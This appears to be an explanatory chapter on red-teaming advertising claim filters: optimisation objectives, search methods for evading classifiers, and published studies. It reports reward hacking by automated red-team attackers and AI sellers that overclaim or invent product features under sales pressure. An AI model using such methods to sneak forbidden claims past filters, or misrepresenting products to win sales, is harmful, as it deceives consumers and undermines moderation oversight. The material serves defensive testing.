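With every term in place, the nose-and-throat draft scores highest. Without the filter, the search selects the express claim, which everyone already knew was forbidden. Without the fluency requirement, it selects the string of keywords, presumably because the judge responds to words such as "sneeze", but no advertiser would pay to run that copy, and readers might take nothing from it.

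Without the judge's estimate, the draft about boxes ties with the one about the nose and throat. Most things one could say about a capsule are harmless, so the generator drifts towards copy like the draft about boxes.

Many training methods need a single number for each draft. Subtraction is an obvious way to get one, but it works badly. Suppose the filter gives each draft a violation probability $p_F(x)$ and the score is $J_c(x)-p_F(x)$. The express claim might get $0.97-0.97=0$ and the draft about boxes $0.01-0.01=0$. A generator that starts from the express claim then loses nothing by drifting to boxes. Multiplication avoids the tie:

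$$R(x)=\begin{cases}J_c(x)\,\bigl(1-p_F(x)\bigr) & \text{if } Q(x)\ge q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Now the express claim gets 0.03 and the boxes get 0.01, while the nose-and-throat draft, with a violation probability of 0.2, gets 0.48. This score only guides the search, because a filter with a strict cutoff could still block a high-scoring draft. The team therefore checks the filter's actual pass-or-block decision before counting a draft as a candidate evasion.

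This objective doesn't require bad intent. A compliance tool that rewrites rejected ads until they pass, and is rewarded for keeping them persuasive, would run nearly the same search.

### Ways to search

Search methods differ in how much access to the filter they need. The filter's owner can read its scores and query it as often as the budget allows. An outside advertiser can usually submit only a limited number of ads and learn whether each one passed.

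| Method | Queries to the filter | What the filter must return |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None while writing | Nothing |
| Best-of-N sampling | N for each finished ad | Pass or block at least; a numeric score also ranks the near misses |
| Fine-tuning on the best candidates | Several for each training example, none afterwards | Preferably a numeric score |
| Reinforcement learning | Often tens of thousands during training, none afterwards | Pass or block is enough |
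| Query-limited rewriting | A few dozen for each ad | A numeric score, in the version described below |

In prompting, the team describes the claim and an advertising style to the generator and asks for drafts. Heineking and colleagues produced their four advertising styles this way. The generator gets no feedback from the filter, so later batches are no better than the first unless someone rewrites the prompt.

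Best-of-N sampling writes N drafts and keeps the one with the best score. If each draft independently has a chance $p$ of meeting the search's conditions, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 5%, ten drafts give a 40% chance and fifty give 92%. Sampling doesn't change the generator, so increasing N can't produce copy that the generator would not write.

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself by training it to write more like the drafts that scored best. A variant uses pairs of drafts. *JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ads hidden in chatbot answers. A Mistral-7B model wrote several answers to the same question, and another instance of the model scored how easy the ad was to spot in each. The researchers paired the most covert answer with the most overt one and trained the generator to prefer the covert one. Because the scores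 came from a prompted model, the method needed no access to the classifier that would later test the answers.

In reinforcement learning the generator keeps writing and adjusting, and learns from failures as well as successes. A common version is group relative policy optimisation. The generator writes a group of drafts for one brief, each draft $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and training makes a draft more or less likely according to its advantage,

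$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every draft in the group fails, every advantage is zero (in practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the generator learns nothing from the group. A search against a strong filter can therefore stall at the start. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this method to train one language model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another. The share of groups that carried any signal rose from 39% to 89% over the course of training. Each run took 36,864 training attacks. The training also penalised the attacker for drifting from the original model, which in a search for ad copy would do part of the fluency term's work.

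Reinforcement learning is also good at exploiting flaws in the score, which is known as reward hacking. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained an attacker on one goal at a time, with a fixed detector supplying the reward. Attacks from this setup were typically less complex, and reward hacking was more common. They saw few significant examples of reward hacking once they trained on many goals and had a judge model score each response against a rubric written for its goal. A single string check or classifier is also a fixed detector, which is a reason to train against several filters and keep the judge in the score.

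### TeamCMU's rewriter and classifier

*TeamCMU at Touché* is the fullest published account of a generator and a detector built against each other for advertising. A team from Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for a 2025 competition with two tasks. In the first, a system answered a user's question and worked an ad for a given product into the answer. The organisers scored it on how often their own classifier missed the ad. In the second, a system had to detect such ads. Neither task's score depended on what the product was supposed to do.

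The team started with the classifier because a weak one would guide the generator poorly. They trained DeBERTa, a small transformer, on the competition's existing data, and it labelled about 98% of held-out examples correctly. But it caught only 34.9% of the ads that the team's own rewriter produced from a prompt. The existing ads were evidently easy to spot, so the high score was weak evidence that the classifier could catch ads inserted in other ways.

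To make training harder, the team generated two more datasets. For the first, five language models invented products and inserted ads for them into ad-free answers. For the second, the team picked real products from 25 categories of Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o summarise each page and list the selling points. GPT-4o then wrote a hard positive, which promoted the product indirectly, and a hard negative, which described it without promoting it. The team trained the last two versions of the classifier with curriculum learning, which arranges training examples by difficulty, and estimated that difficulty from an earlier version's outputs.

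The rewriter, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, took an ad-free answer and a product and returned an answer with an ad in it. It worked in three modes:

- **Prompted:** the model followed instructions drawn from the marketing literature, such as to promote the product indirectly.
- **Fine-tuned:** for each training example the team generated five rewrites and trained the model on the one to which classifier V0.4 gave the lowest ad probability.
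- **Best-of-10:** the prompted model wrote ten rewrites and the system kept the one that V0.4 scored lowest.

The table shows the share of ads each classifier caught when the rewriter ran at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the rewriter's word choices are.

| Classifier | Change in training | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0.0 | Existing data only | 34.9% | 18.9% | 32.2% |
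| V0.1 | Adds invented products, one prompt | 86.8% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| V0.2 | Uses twelve prompts instead of one | 74.0% | 51.7% | 41.9% |
| V0.3 | Adds the Wikipedia examples | 85.3% | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| V0.4 | Adds curriculum learning | 91.9% | 61.9% | 49.8% |
| V0.5 | Repeats the Wikipedia examples for balance | 69.4% | 49.8% | 46.9% |

The team chose V0.4 to steer the other two modes because it was the strongest against prompted rewrites. Synthetic data clearly helped, but the results of the intermediate versions are hard to explain. Using twelve prompts gave a weaker classifier than using one, and repeating the Wikipedia examples lost much of the improvement. These figures count only ads, so they do not show how many ad-free answers each version flagged. On the competition's detection task, where other models had written the ads, V0.4 had a precision of 94.5% but a recall of only 47.9%,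 and it placed third among 16 entries.

Fine-tuning the rewriter on V0.4's feedback cut V0.4's detection rate from 91.9% to 61.9%, and using that feedback for best-of-10 selection cut it to 49.8%. At a temperature of 0.5, however, fine-tuning was slightly more effective. V0.4 caught 46.2% of fine-tuned rewrites and 47.7% of best-of-10 rewrites, compared with 89.0% of prompted ones. The fine-tuned rewriter also costs less to run because it needs no queries once trained.

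Ten tries helped the generator less than independent tries would have, especially at the lower temperature. At temperature 1.0, V0.4 missed 8.15% of single rewrites. If ten tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, V0.4 would catch $0.9185^{10}$, or 43%, of the best-of-10 ads, but it caught 50%. At 0.5, the same calculation predicts 31%, but V0.4 caught 48%. Some products are probably harder to hide than others, which would reduce the benefit of extra tries at both temperatures. The gap may also be larger at 0.5 because a less random generator writes ten similar drafts, which the classifier tends to catch or miss together.

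### Transfer to the hidden classifier

Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025), the organisers, describe in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* testing the rewriters with a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier that the teams could not query. Each submission supplied 367 responses to 100 queries. The classifier caught 85.8% of the ads from the best-of-10 rewriter and 99.6% of those from the organisers' baseline. If one response per query had no ad, it missed about 38 of the rewriter's 267 ads and one of the baseline's.

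About half of the ads passed V0.4, and only a seventh passed an unfamiliar classifier. The direction of this difference is probably right, but the two figures are not strictly comparable as a measure of transfer because they come from different sets of responses and from classifiers with different designs and training data. The team also used V0.4 to select the responses on which it then tested V0.4, so the 49.8% reflects a search for that classifier's weak points.

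Comparison with the baseline also does not show how much the search contributed. The baseline copied the most relevant passage from the source documents and added a stock sentence telling interested readers to consider the product, so almost any fluent rewrite would be harder to detect. The improvement over the baseline could therefore come largely from better writing. The useful comparison would be the same rewriter without best-of-10, but no team entered it.

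In one comparison, the organisers held the text constant by running every team's classifier on every team's responses. V0.4 caught 22.5% of the ads in its own team's entry, while the hidden classifier caught 85.8% of them. V0.4 caught between 54% and 81% of the ads in other teams' entries, so Best-of-10 had evidently exploited weaknesses particular to V0.4. Yet two classifiers from a rival team, Git Gud, caught only 12.0% and 8.2% of the same ads, their lowest rates on any entry, even though the Carnegie Mellon team had not optimised against either. The best detector from Dutta and colleagues caught 71.2%, about the same as on other entries. A red team that tested only one held-out filter could therefore have concluded either that the ads transfer or that they don't, depending on which filter it chose.

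A similar pattern appears among the Carnegie Mellon team's own classifiers. Best-of-10 steered by V0.4 lowered the detection rates of V0.1, V0.2 and V0.3 by about 32 or 33 percentage points, although none of them was used in the selection. They shared much of their training data with V0.4. V0.0 was not trained on any of the synthetic data, and its rate fell by less than three points, but it was already missing most of the ads.

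Generators did not need access to a trained classifier to evade the hidden one. The hidden classifier had its lowest recall in the competition, 72.1%, against the generator that Dutta and colleagues trained on a prompted model's preferences. That generator differed from the best-of-10 one in its base model and in how it answered questions, so the result does not show that preference training works better than best-of-10. But it suggests that keeping a filter's scores secret offers limited protection.

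When the organisers read a sample of up to 100 responses from each submission, they found 20 that attached the product's selling points to something else. This happened only with very general products, such as "health insurance plan". The hidden classifier labelled these responses as ad-free, so they raised the teams' evasion scores even though they didn't promote the product. A score that included a takeaway term would have given these responses no credit.

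The search methods carry over to claim filters better than the percentages do. A covert ad succeeds by being inconspicuous, and the same subtlety may hide it from both the classifier and the reader. Copy that evades a claim filter has to hide the claim from the filter while readers still notice it, and these requirements conflict. The team did not test human readers and acknowledged that people might easily spot an ad that a classifier misses. That would be a failure for a covert ad, but a red team is looking for forbidden claims that readers spot and the filter misses.

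### Rewriting with fifty queries

The methods so far write new copy, but a generator can also start from a text that the filter blocks and alter it a little at a time. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion built TREPAT to do this against classifiers of low-credibility content (*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, 2024). They allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social media platforms let a user submit 10 to 100 posts a day. Earlier methods could need several thousand queries for one success.

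TREPAT splits the text into fragments and uses a language model to rephrase each one. It compares every rephrasing with the original and breaks the difference into small changes, such as "rise of" becoming "surge in". It applies the changes one at a time and, after each round, keeps the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original label. The search ends when the label flips or the queries run out. A simpler variant skips the small changes and submits whole rephrasings.

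The researchers tested both variants on four kinds of text. The table shows how often each method changed the decision of a classifier based on BERT. The comparison method, BERT-ATTACK, replaces individual words.

| Text | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
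| Rumour threads | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news articles | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

Full rephrasings flipped more decisions than small changes did but strayed further from the original. On the propaganda sentences, they scored 0.54 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.71 for the small changes. BERT-ATTACK and the small-change version tied on these sentences on the study's main score, which multiplies the success rate by similarity in meaning and in spelling. Ads are also short, so a method designed to save queries on long documents may have less of an advantage on them.

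The size of the rephrasing model mattered little. Of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest scored best on two of the four tasks. Newer and larger classifiers were not necessarily harder to fool than BERT.

Automatic similarity measures often disagree with people, so Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare TREPAT's successful rewrites with those of the best competing method on 350 instances. When the linguists had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They found its language more natural in 40% to 59% of cases. One competing rewrite replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", which changed the classifier's decision but ruined the sentence. When both linguists had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% of the time on naturalness.

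This check is limited evidence because the percentages don't measure the share of rewrites that kept the original meaning. The linguists said only which of two altered texts was closer to the original, and the percentages exclude cases where they answered "both" or "neither".

Preserving the meaning is also the wrong constraint for testing much of what a claim filter has to catch. TREPAT starts from a blocked text and stays close to it, so from "Tarn prevents colds" it would mostly produce rewordings and hardly ever reach the testimonial about Ines, which shares almost no words with that sentence. A red team could keep the step-by-step search but replace the similarity measure with the judge's estimate, so that the copy could change by any amount as long as it still conveyed the claim.

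TREPAT needs the classifier's numeric score, but a user of a real platform would typically see only that a post was rejected. The researchers kept this requirement so that companies could use the tool to test their own filters but outsiders could not easily use it to attack those filters.

### Keeping the search from repeating itself

The objective so far scores one ad at a time, and a generator can do very well on it by writing the same ad a thousand times. That would give the filter's owner one weakness to fix and no information about any others. The team therefore also needs to score the whole set of successful drafts. A common measure of variety is the average distance between pairs,

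$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $k$ is the number of drafts and $d$ is small when two texts have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents meaning. The team can add $D$ to the reward, or simply monitor it during training.

Tava reports three runs without such a term. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the model it attacked was regularly retrained on the successful attacks. After 24 updates of the attacker, the average distance between attacks with the same goal was 37% to 39% lower than for the untrained attacker. The success rate of its first attempts on a fixed target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training.

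Part of the decline may be an artefact of length, because the attacks grew longer and long texts tend to have closer embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the decline was 28% to 32%. The runs also differed, with one family making up 79% of the final successes in one run and only 32% in another. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a team that checked only the first few rounds would have missed the decline. Tava ran no version with a diversity reward or an unchanging target, so the experiment shows that attacks narrowed under this kind of training but not why.

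Adding a diversity reward is the direct way to get more varied attacks, but the results are mixed. Padmakumar and colleagues found that it sometimes produced an attacker that was more varied and more successful on goals it had not trained on. It also made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. Without the diversity reward, successful attacks were slightly less varied on average after reinforcement learning than before it, though the better-trained attackers tended to be more varied than the others.

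Variety can also come from the instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues had a large model write many specific examples of each goal and many ways to disguise a request, then combined them into 36,220 training prompts. Their attacker's average success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% for goals used in training, and from 20.9% to 29.4% for new ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier separated the choice of goals from the writing of attacks in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They also rewarded each attack for differing from the attacker's past attempts, and reported much greater variety while success rates stayed high.

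For Tarn, the claim stays fixed, so the variety has to come from the brief. One brief might ask for a customer's story, another for a description of an ingredient, and a third for seasonal copy. Each piece of copy competes for the best score only with others written for the same brief, so a very effective customer story cannot displace the other kinds.

All of these studies concern attacks on chatbots, and their measures of variety don't fully suit advertising. Changing Ines to Omar and the office to a school would increase the measured distance between two testimonials without changing the trick. Tava notes the same weakness, that paraphrases of one template can escape a test for near-duplicates. A better measure for a claim filter would group evasions by the inference readers have to make, such as that a customer is healthy because of the product. The diversity term should also apply only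 to drafts that pass the filter and that the judge rates highly. Otherwise the generator can raise its diversity score by writing varied but irrelevant remarks, for example about boxes.

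## Compliance rewriters and sales-trained models

Some advertising companies train models to get rejected ads approved, and others train them to write ads that sell. Both goals can push copy towards evasions without anyone intending to deceive.

*R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a red team's search, a system that the Chinese technology company Tencent built to repair rejected video ads. Platforms reject millions of ads a day, too many for people to fix by hand. The system rewrites forbidden claims in both the speech and the on-screen text.

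### How R³ repairs an ad

The system splits the ad's text into sentences and gives them to a language model along with the rule that the ad broke. The model returns a list of edits, each pairing an original sentence with its replacement. Software then replaces the sentences, generates the new audio in a clone of the speaker's voice and redraws the subtitles.

The team needed examples of good rewrites to train the model, but human labelling was too expensive, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write them. When its first attempt at an ad failed, Gemini kept revising until a version complied, then compared the failed and successful versions and recorded what had made the difference. Later prompts included these lessons, one of which was to delete a word such as "ultimate" instead of looking for a synonym. The lessons in effect describe what the moderation system accepts and rejects, which would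 also be useful to a red team.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the resulting examples. They then used group relative policy optimisation, with eight rewrites of each ad competing against each other. The training set held about 11,000 ads. The reward was

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{for}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{com}}+R_{\text{com}}\,(\lambda_3R_{\text{edit}}+\lambda_4R_{\text{coh}}).$$

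- $R_{\text{for}}$ rewards a valid list of edits whose original sentences match the ad exactly.
- $R_{\text{com}}$ is 1 if Tencent's production violation detector passes the rewritten ad, and 0 if not.
- $R_{\text{edit}}$ is 1 if the rewrite changes no more than $\tau$ sentences, and falls steadily towards 0 as it changes more. The team found that $\tau=7$ worked best.
- $R_{\text{coh}}$ is the share of edits that a judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, accepts as fluent and faithful to the original.

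Because $R_{\text{com}}$ multiplies the last two terms, a rewrite that the detector blocks gets no credit for being short or faithful.

Training had two stages. In the first, the weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ were 0.3, 5, 0 and 0, so the model could rewrite as heavily as needed to get past the detector. The team chose these weights because a model penalised for edits from the start tends to make tiny changes that leave the violation in place. In the second stage, the weights were 0.1, 5, 0.4 and 0.5.

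In the second stage, a well-formatted rewrite with few edits receives 6.0 points if it passes and keeps the message, 5.5 if it passes but loses the message, and 0.1 if the detector blocks it. The half point for the message can matter because the training method scores each rewrite relative to the other seven. If all eight pass, the 5 points for passing cancel out, and only the edit count and the message make a difference.

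### What the tests measured

On about 1,000 held-out ads, 85.5% of R³'s rewrites were compliant, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Flash prompted directly. The rate was 98.9% for superlatives, 96.6% for absolute claims and 93.6% for specific figures, but only 76.2% for misleading exaggerations. A rewriter can usually delete "No.1" without changing the rest of the sentence, but an exaggeration of what a product does may be spread across the whole ad, which makes it harder to remove and more like an implied claim.

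Chen and colleagues also trained versions with some of the rewards switched off.

| Training | Compliant | Sentences changed per ad | Coherent | Compliant and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 82.6% | 7.7 | 87.5% | 72.2% |
| Adds the reward for passing | 89.9% | 11.3 | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Adds all rewards at once | 83.1% | 6.6 | 92.8% | 77.2% |
| Adds all rewards in two stages | 85.5% | 7.5 | 94.7% | 81.0% |

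The version rewarded only for passing complied most often, and did so by changing the most text. Asking the model to preserve the message and limit its edits lowered compliance by 4.4 percentage points, even with the two-stage training. Some ads seem hard to get approved without losing part of their message.

The test was not independent of the training, because Gemini 3 Flash judged coherence in both. The paper doesn't name the detector that produced the test's compliance rates, but it was probably the production detector again, and the paper acknowledges that the system is "optimized against a specific moderation system". If the test did use the production detector, the 85.5% measures how often R³ passes the detector it trained on. Another filter might give different results, as the competition organisers' classifier did for the Carnegie Mellon team's hidden ads.

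Tencent also tested R³ for three days on a live platform against the version fine-tuned only on examples. Compliance rose from 83.9% to 86.5%, and advertisers adopted R³'s rewrites 21% more often in relative terms. The company kept the absolute rates confidential, so the rise could be from 10% to 12.1% or from 50% to 60.5%. Advertisers evidently preferred R³'s rewrites, but the reason is unclear, because an advertiser whose main selling point was the forbidden claim would also prefer a rewrite that kept it.

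### How the objective compares with a red team's

The judge's rubric gives full marks to an edit that fully preserves "the core marketing message" and only swaps banned terms for compliant synonyms. An edit that loses key product information gets no marks. This makes sense for "We are the No.1 education app in the market", one of the paper's examples, because removing the superlative leaves a lawful message about an education app. It doesn't make sense for "Tarn prevents colds", because the core marketing message is the forbidden claim.

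The table compares R³'s second-stage reward with the red-team scores worked out earlier for the same drafts. It assumes that the detector passes the last two drafts and that the judge follows the rubric literally.

| Rewrite of "Tarn prevents colds." | Detector | Core message | R³ reward | Red-team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Block | Kept | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| "Tarn comes in boxes of thirty." | Pass | Lost | 5.5 | 0.01 |
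| "Tarn helps maintain a healthy nose and throat all winter." | Pass | Kept | 6.0 | 0.48 |

Both objectives rank the nose-and-throat draft first. R³'s reward also scores the boxes highly, but they are worthless to a red team. R³ would therefore settle for harmless copy if it found nothing better, while a red team would keep searching. But R³'s reward doesn't distinguish a rewrite that keeps a lawful message from one that keeps the forbidden claim in other words. Only the detector could do that, and the nose-and-throat draft is a problem because the detector missed it.

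Chen and colleagues were trying to do the opposite. They prompt the model to keep the commercial intent, "remove only the violating parts", and eliminate any suspicion of a violation. Their instructions for writing lessons specifically request cases where a synonym still broke the rule, such as replacing "No.1" with "First Choice". Many rejected ads contain a lawful message worth saving. An ad that promises a cream will make you look 20 years younger can still say that the cream moisturises, if it does. They complained that methods before R³ rewrote too much and destroyed lawful content along with the violation.

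The R³ team didn't measure what readers took from the approved rewrites, so it is unknown whether the rewrites still convey the banned claims. The paper contains no evidence of this, but its compliance rates can't rule it out.

An operator could close the gap by adding the judge that a red team uses, with its preference reversed. For a rewritten ad $x'$ and forbidden claim $c$, the compliance reward would become

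$$R'_{\text{com}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F(x')=\text{pass and } J_c(x')<t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The nose-and-throat draft would then earn 0.1 if the judge recognised the claim. The operator would have to write down the forbidden claim for each ad, which R³ doesn't require, and would need a judge that agreed with human readers.

### Models rewarded for clicks and sales

Baidu, a Chinese search company, trains an ad-writing model with a reward for both persuasion and compliance. The reward, described in *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), combines scores for quality and variety with the predicted share of people shown an ad who click and then convert, for example by buying. Part of the quality score penalises each blacklisted word, which in effect builds a string check into training. Another part uses a model's judgment of whether the copy is risky or misleading.

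The team added the rewards one at a time and measured each model after 150 training steps. Semantic quality covers correctness, relevance and risk control.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Adds conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Adds variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Adds semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Rewarding conversion more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but semantic quality fell sharply. Rewarding semantic quality restored it but removed most of the conversion gain. You would expect this if much of the copy that scored best for conversion was wrong, irrelevant or risky. The single quality score doesn't distinguish these problems, and irrelevant copy is a much smaller worry here than false copy. The conversion rates in the table are also a model's predictions.

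The deployed version, which uses all the rewards and applies some penalties to individual words, raised actual conversions by 9.2% over an older production model. Baidu's risk-control system passed 94.0% of its ads, up from 73.0% for the older model. Sales and compliance therefore improved together, and the quality reward probably prevented much of the damage shown in the second row. As with R³, however, the compliance figure comes from an automatic filter.

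Meta's ad writer, AdLlama, had no comparable safeguard in its reward. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to learn which ad text drew more clicks, using about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text. They trained AdLlama to score well on this model, with penalties for long text and for drifting too far from the original model, but none for inaccuracy. In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%.

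Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the claims in the ads became less accurate, so the experiment mainly shows how strong the commercial incentive is. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run and could reject false ones. When training went on too long, the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so the team picked an earlier version of the model. They could see that failure by reading the ads, but an unsupported claim that attracts clicks would still read well.

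Procter & Gamble tests its copy on consumer panels. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's Claim Advisor tool. The tool shows a language model examples from past surveys, in which consumers picked the best and worst claims from short lists, and prompts it to write one that would do better. In three survey rounds of 30 claims each, the share rated highly appealing was 20% in the first round, which used human-written claims, and 33% and 100% in the next two, which used the tool's claims.

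The last figure may exaggerate the improvement. If the claims in each round were compared only with each other, the average score could not rise, because every list has exactly one winner. Thirty nearly identical claims would all score close to that average, and could all pass a cutoff set below it. The surveys also measured appeal, which is weak evidence of what people would believe about the product. New claims still go through technical tests and legal review before the company uses them.

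### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on buyers' choices makes sales copy less honest. They took descriptions of electronics from Amazon, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing, and asked a language model to write sales pitches that stayed true to them. For each training product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated buyers, played by GPT-4o mini as different characters, chose between them. The buyers did not see the original description, so they could not tell whether a claim had any support.

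One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the pitch most buyers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the reasons buyers gave. GPT-4o then checked the test products' pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model and method | Win rate against untrained version | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Extra pitches flagged, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
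| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 5 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 4 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 1 |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 3 |

Misrepresentation rose by a relative 57% in the first row and 14% in the last, but in absolute terms training added between one and five flagged pitches in about a thousand. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised win rate by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

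The results in the table also don't look much like a trade of accuracy for sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most, but its win rate barely changed. Llama sold better after training, but the evidence that it misrepresented more is weak. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and for Llama trained with text feedback, the whole increase came from one check. The other two flagged exactly as many pitches after training as before.

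A repeat with a different audience gives stronger support. These simulated buyers were described only by age, sex, education, location and income. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1% of its contests, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every check after training found a higher rate than every check before it. Misrepresentation increased in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. This is fairly convincing evidence of an increase, but its size is uncertain. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on only 20 sales pitches, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent, which would be as large as most of the rates in the table.

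The persuasive gain carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%. The significance test treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person and each product contributed many of them, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The study tested persuasion and was not a copy test, because participants didn't say what they believed about the products.

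The paper's main example of misrepresentation is a pitch for a watch case that mentions its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. This is an unsupported express claim, which a check against the product data should block. No filter screened the pitches before buyers saw them, so hinting at a claim had no advantage over stating it plainly. Adding a filter to the reward would penalise the express claims it catches but not the implied ones it misses, though El and Zou did not test this.

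Other experiments on training for persuasion have had mixed results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 91,000 political conversations, in which training methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal raised the deception rate by only 2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically clear. The run was short, and the researchers treat the result as only a hint about the direction of the effect.

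### Competition without any training

A model can also overclaim simply because its instructions tell it to compete. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers write descriptions of real data-collection tools, such as programs that fetch product details from Amazon. The only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Each seller saw a sample of its tool's output, so the researchers could count claims that the sample contradicted.

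After 19 rounds of rewriting, sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 unsupported claims per description on the Amazon tools. Sellers running on four other current models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, made at most 0.8, close to the 0.5 in the vendors' original descriptions. The Gemini sellers also copied each other's wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and the AI buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%. Asking sellers, in one added sentence, to claim only what their tool returned made the overclaiming mild.

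Telling a model to be honest doesn't always work. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants to be honest and also to win sales or match their rivals. The merchants still invented product attributes, with fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. The models were older than those Tang and colleagues used, and the prompts pushed much harder. When four language models acted as buyers, they preferred a listing padded with invented features to the honest version at least 80% of the time. A generator rewarded by buyers like these would get more reward by inventing features, even if nobody had asked it to.

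## Testing what readers take away from an ad

A copy test measures $s_c(x)$, the share of readers who take the forbidden claim from an ad. During the search, the judge only estimates this share.

Experiments have long shown that people confuse what an ad suggests with what it states. For *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977), Richard Harris played people mock commercials and asked them to judge statements about the products as true, false or undetermined. One commercial urged listeners to get through a winter without colds and told them to take Eradicold pills. It never stated that the pills prevent colds, but listeners often accepted such implied claims as true. In *Deception by Implication* (1988), Burke, DeSarbo, Oliver and Robertson compared ads for pain relievers and found that only implying a false claim also increased false beliefs.

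Most public knowledge about copy-test design comes from legal disputes, in which each side had good reason to look for faults in the other's survey.

### Who takes part and what they see

The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) describes how the agency prepares a copy test for a case. A specialist in consumer surveys decides who belongs in the sample and writes the questionnaire. A research company then recruits people (usually in shopping malls at that time), shows them the ad and immediately asks them about it. Some commercial tests wait 24 to 72 hours before asking, but those tests mainly measure how memorable the ad is.

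The sample should represent the people the ad is aimed at. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case in which the FTC accused Stouffer of falsely implying in its ads that Lean Cuisine frozen meals were low in sodium. The FTC's expert surveyed women aged 25 to 54 who did most of their household's food shopping, had bought a frozen entrée in the past three months, and were not on a medically supervised diet. Stouffer objected that this left out men, dieters, and younger and older women. The judge accepted the sample because nothing showed that the missing groups would have answered differently, and because the women surveyed were the "bull's eye" of the ads' target.

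For Tarn, the team could recruit adults who have bought a supplement in the past year. It should randomly assign each person to see the test ad or a control ad that leaves out the suspect element. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers suggests that the copy had an effect. Each person should see only one Tarn ad, because anyone who reads several would start to guess what the survey is about.

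Testing ads for invented products is an established method. For its *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising*, the FTC showed people ads for a fictitious minestrone soup and Swiss cheese, and used control ads that made no health claim. The products didn't exist, so nobody could have seen an earlier campaign for them.

### Open questions before closed ones

Copy tests usually start with general questions and narrow towards the claim at issue. A questionnaire for Tarn might run as follows:

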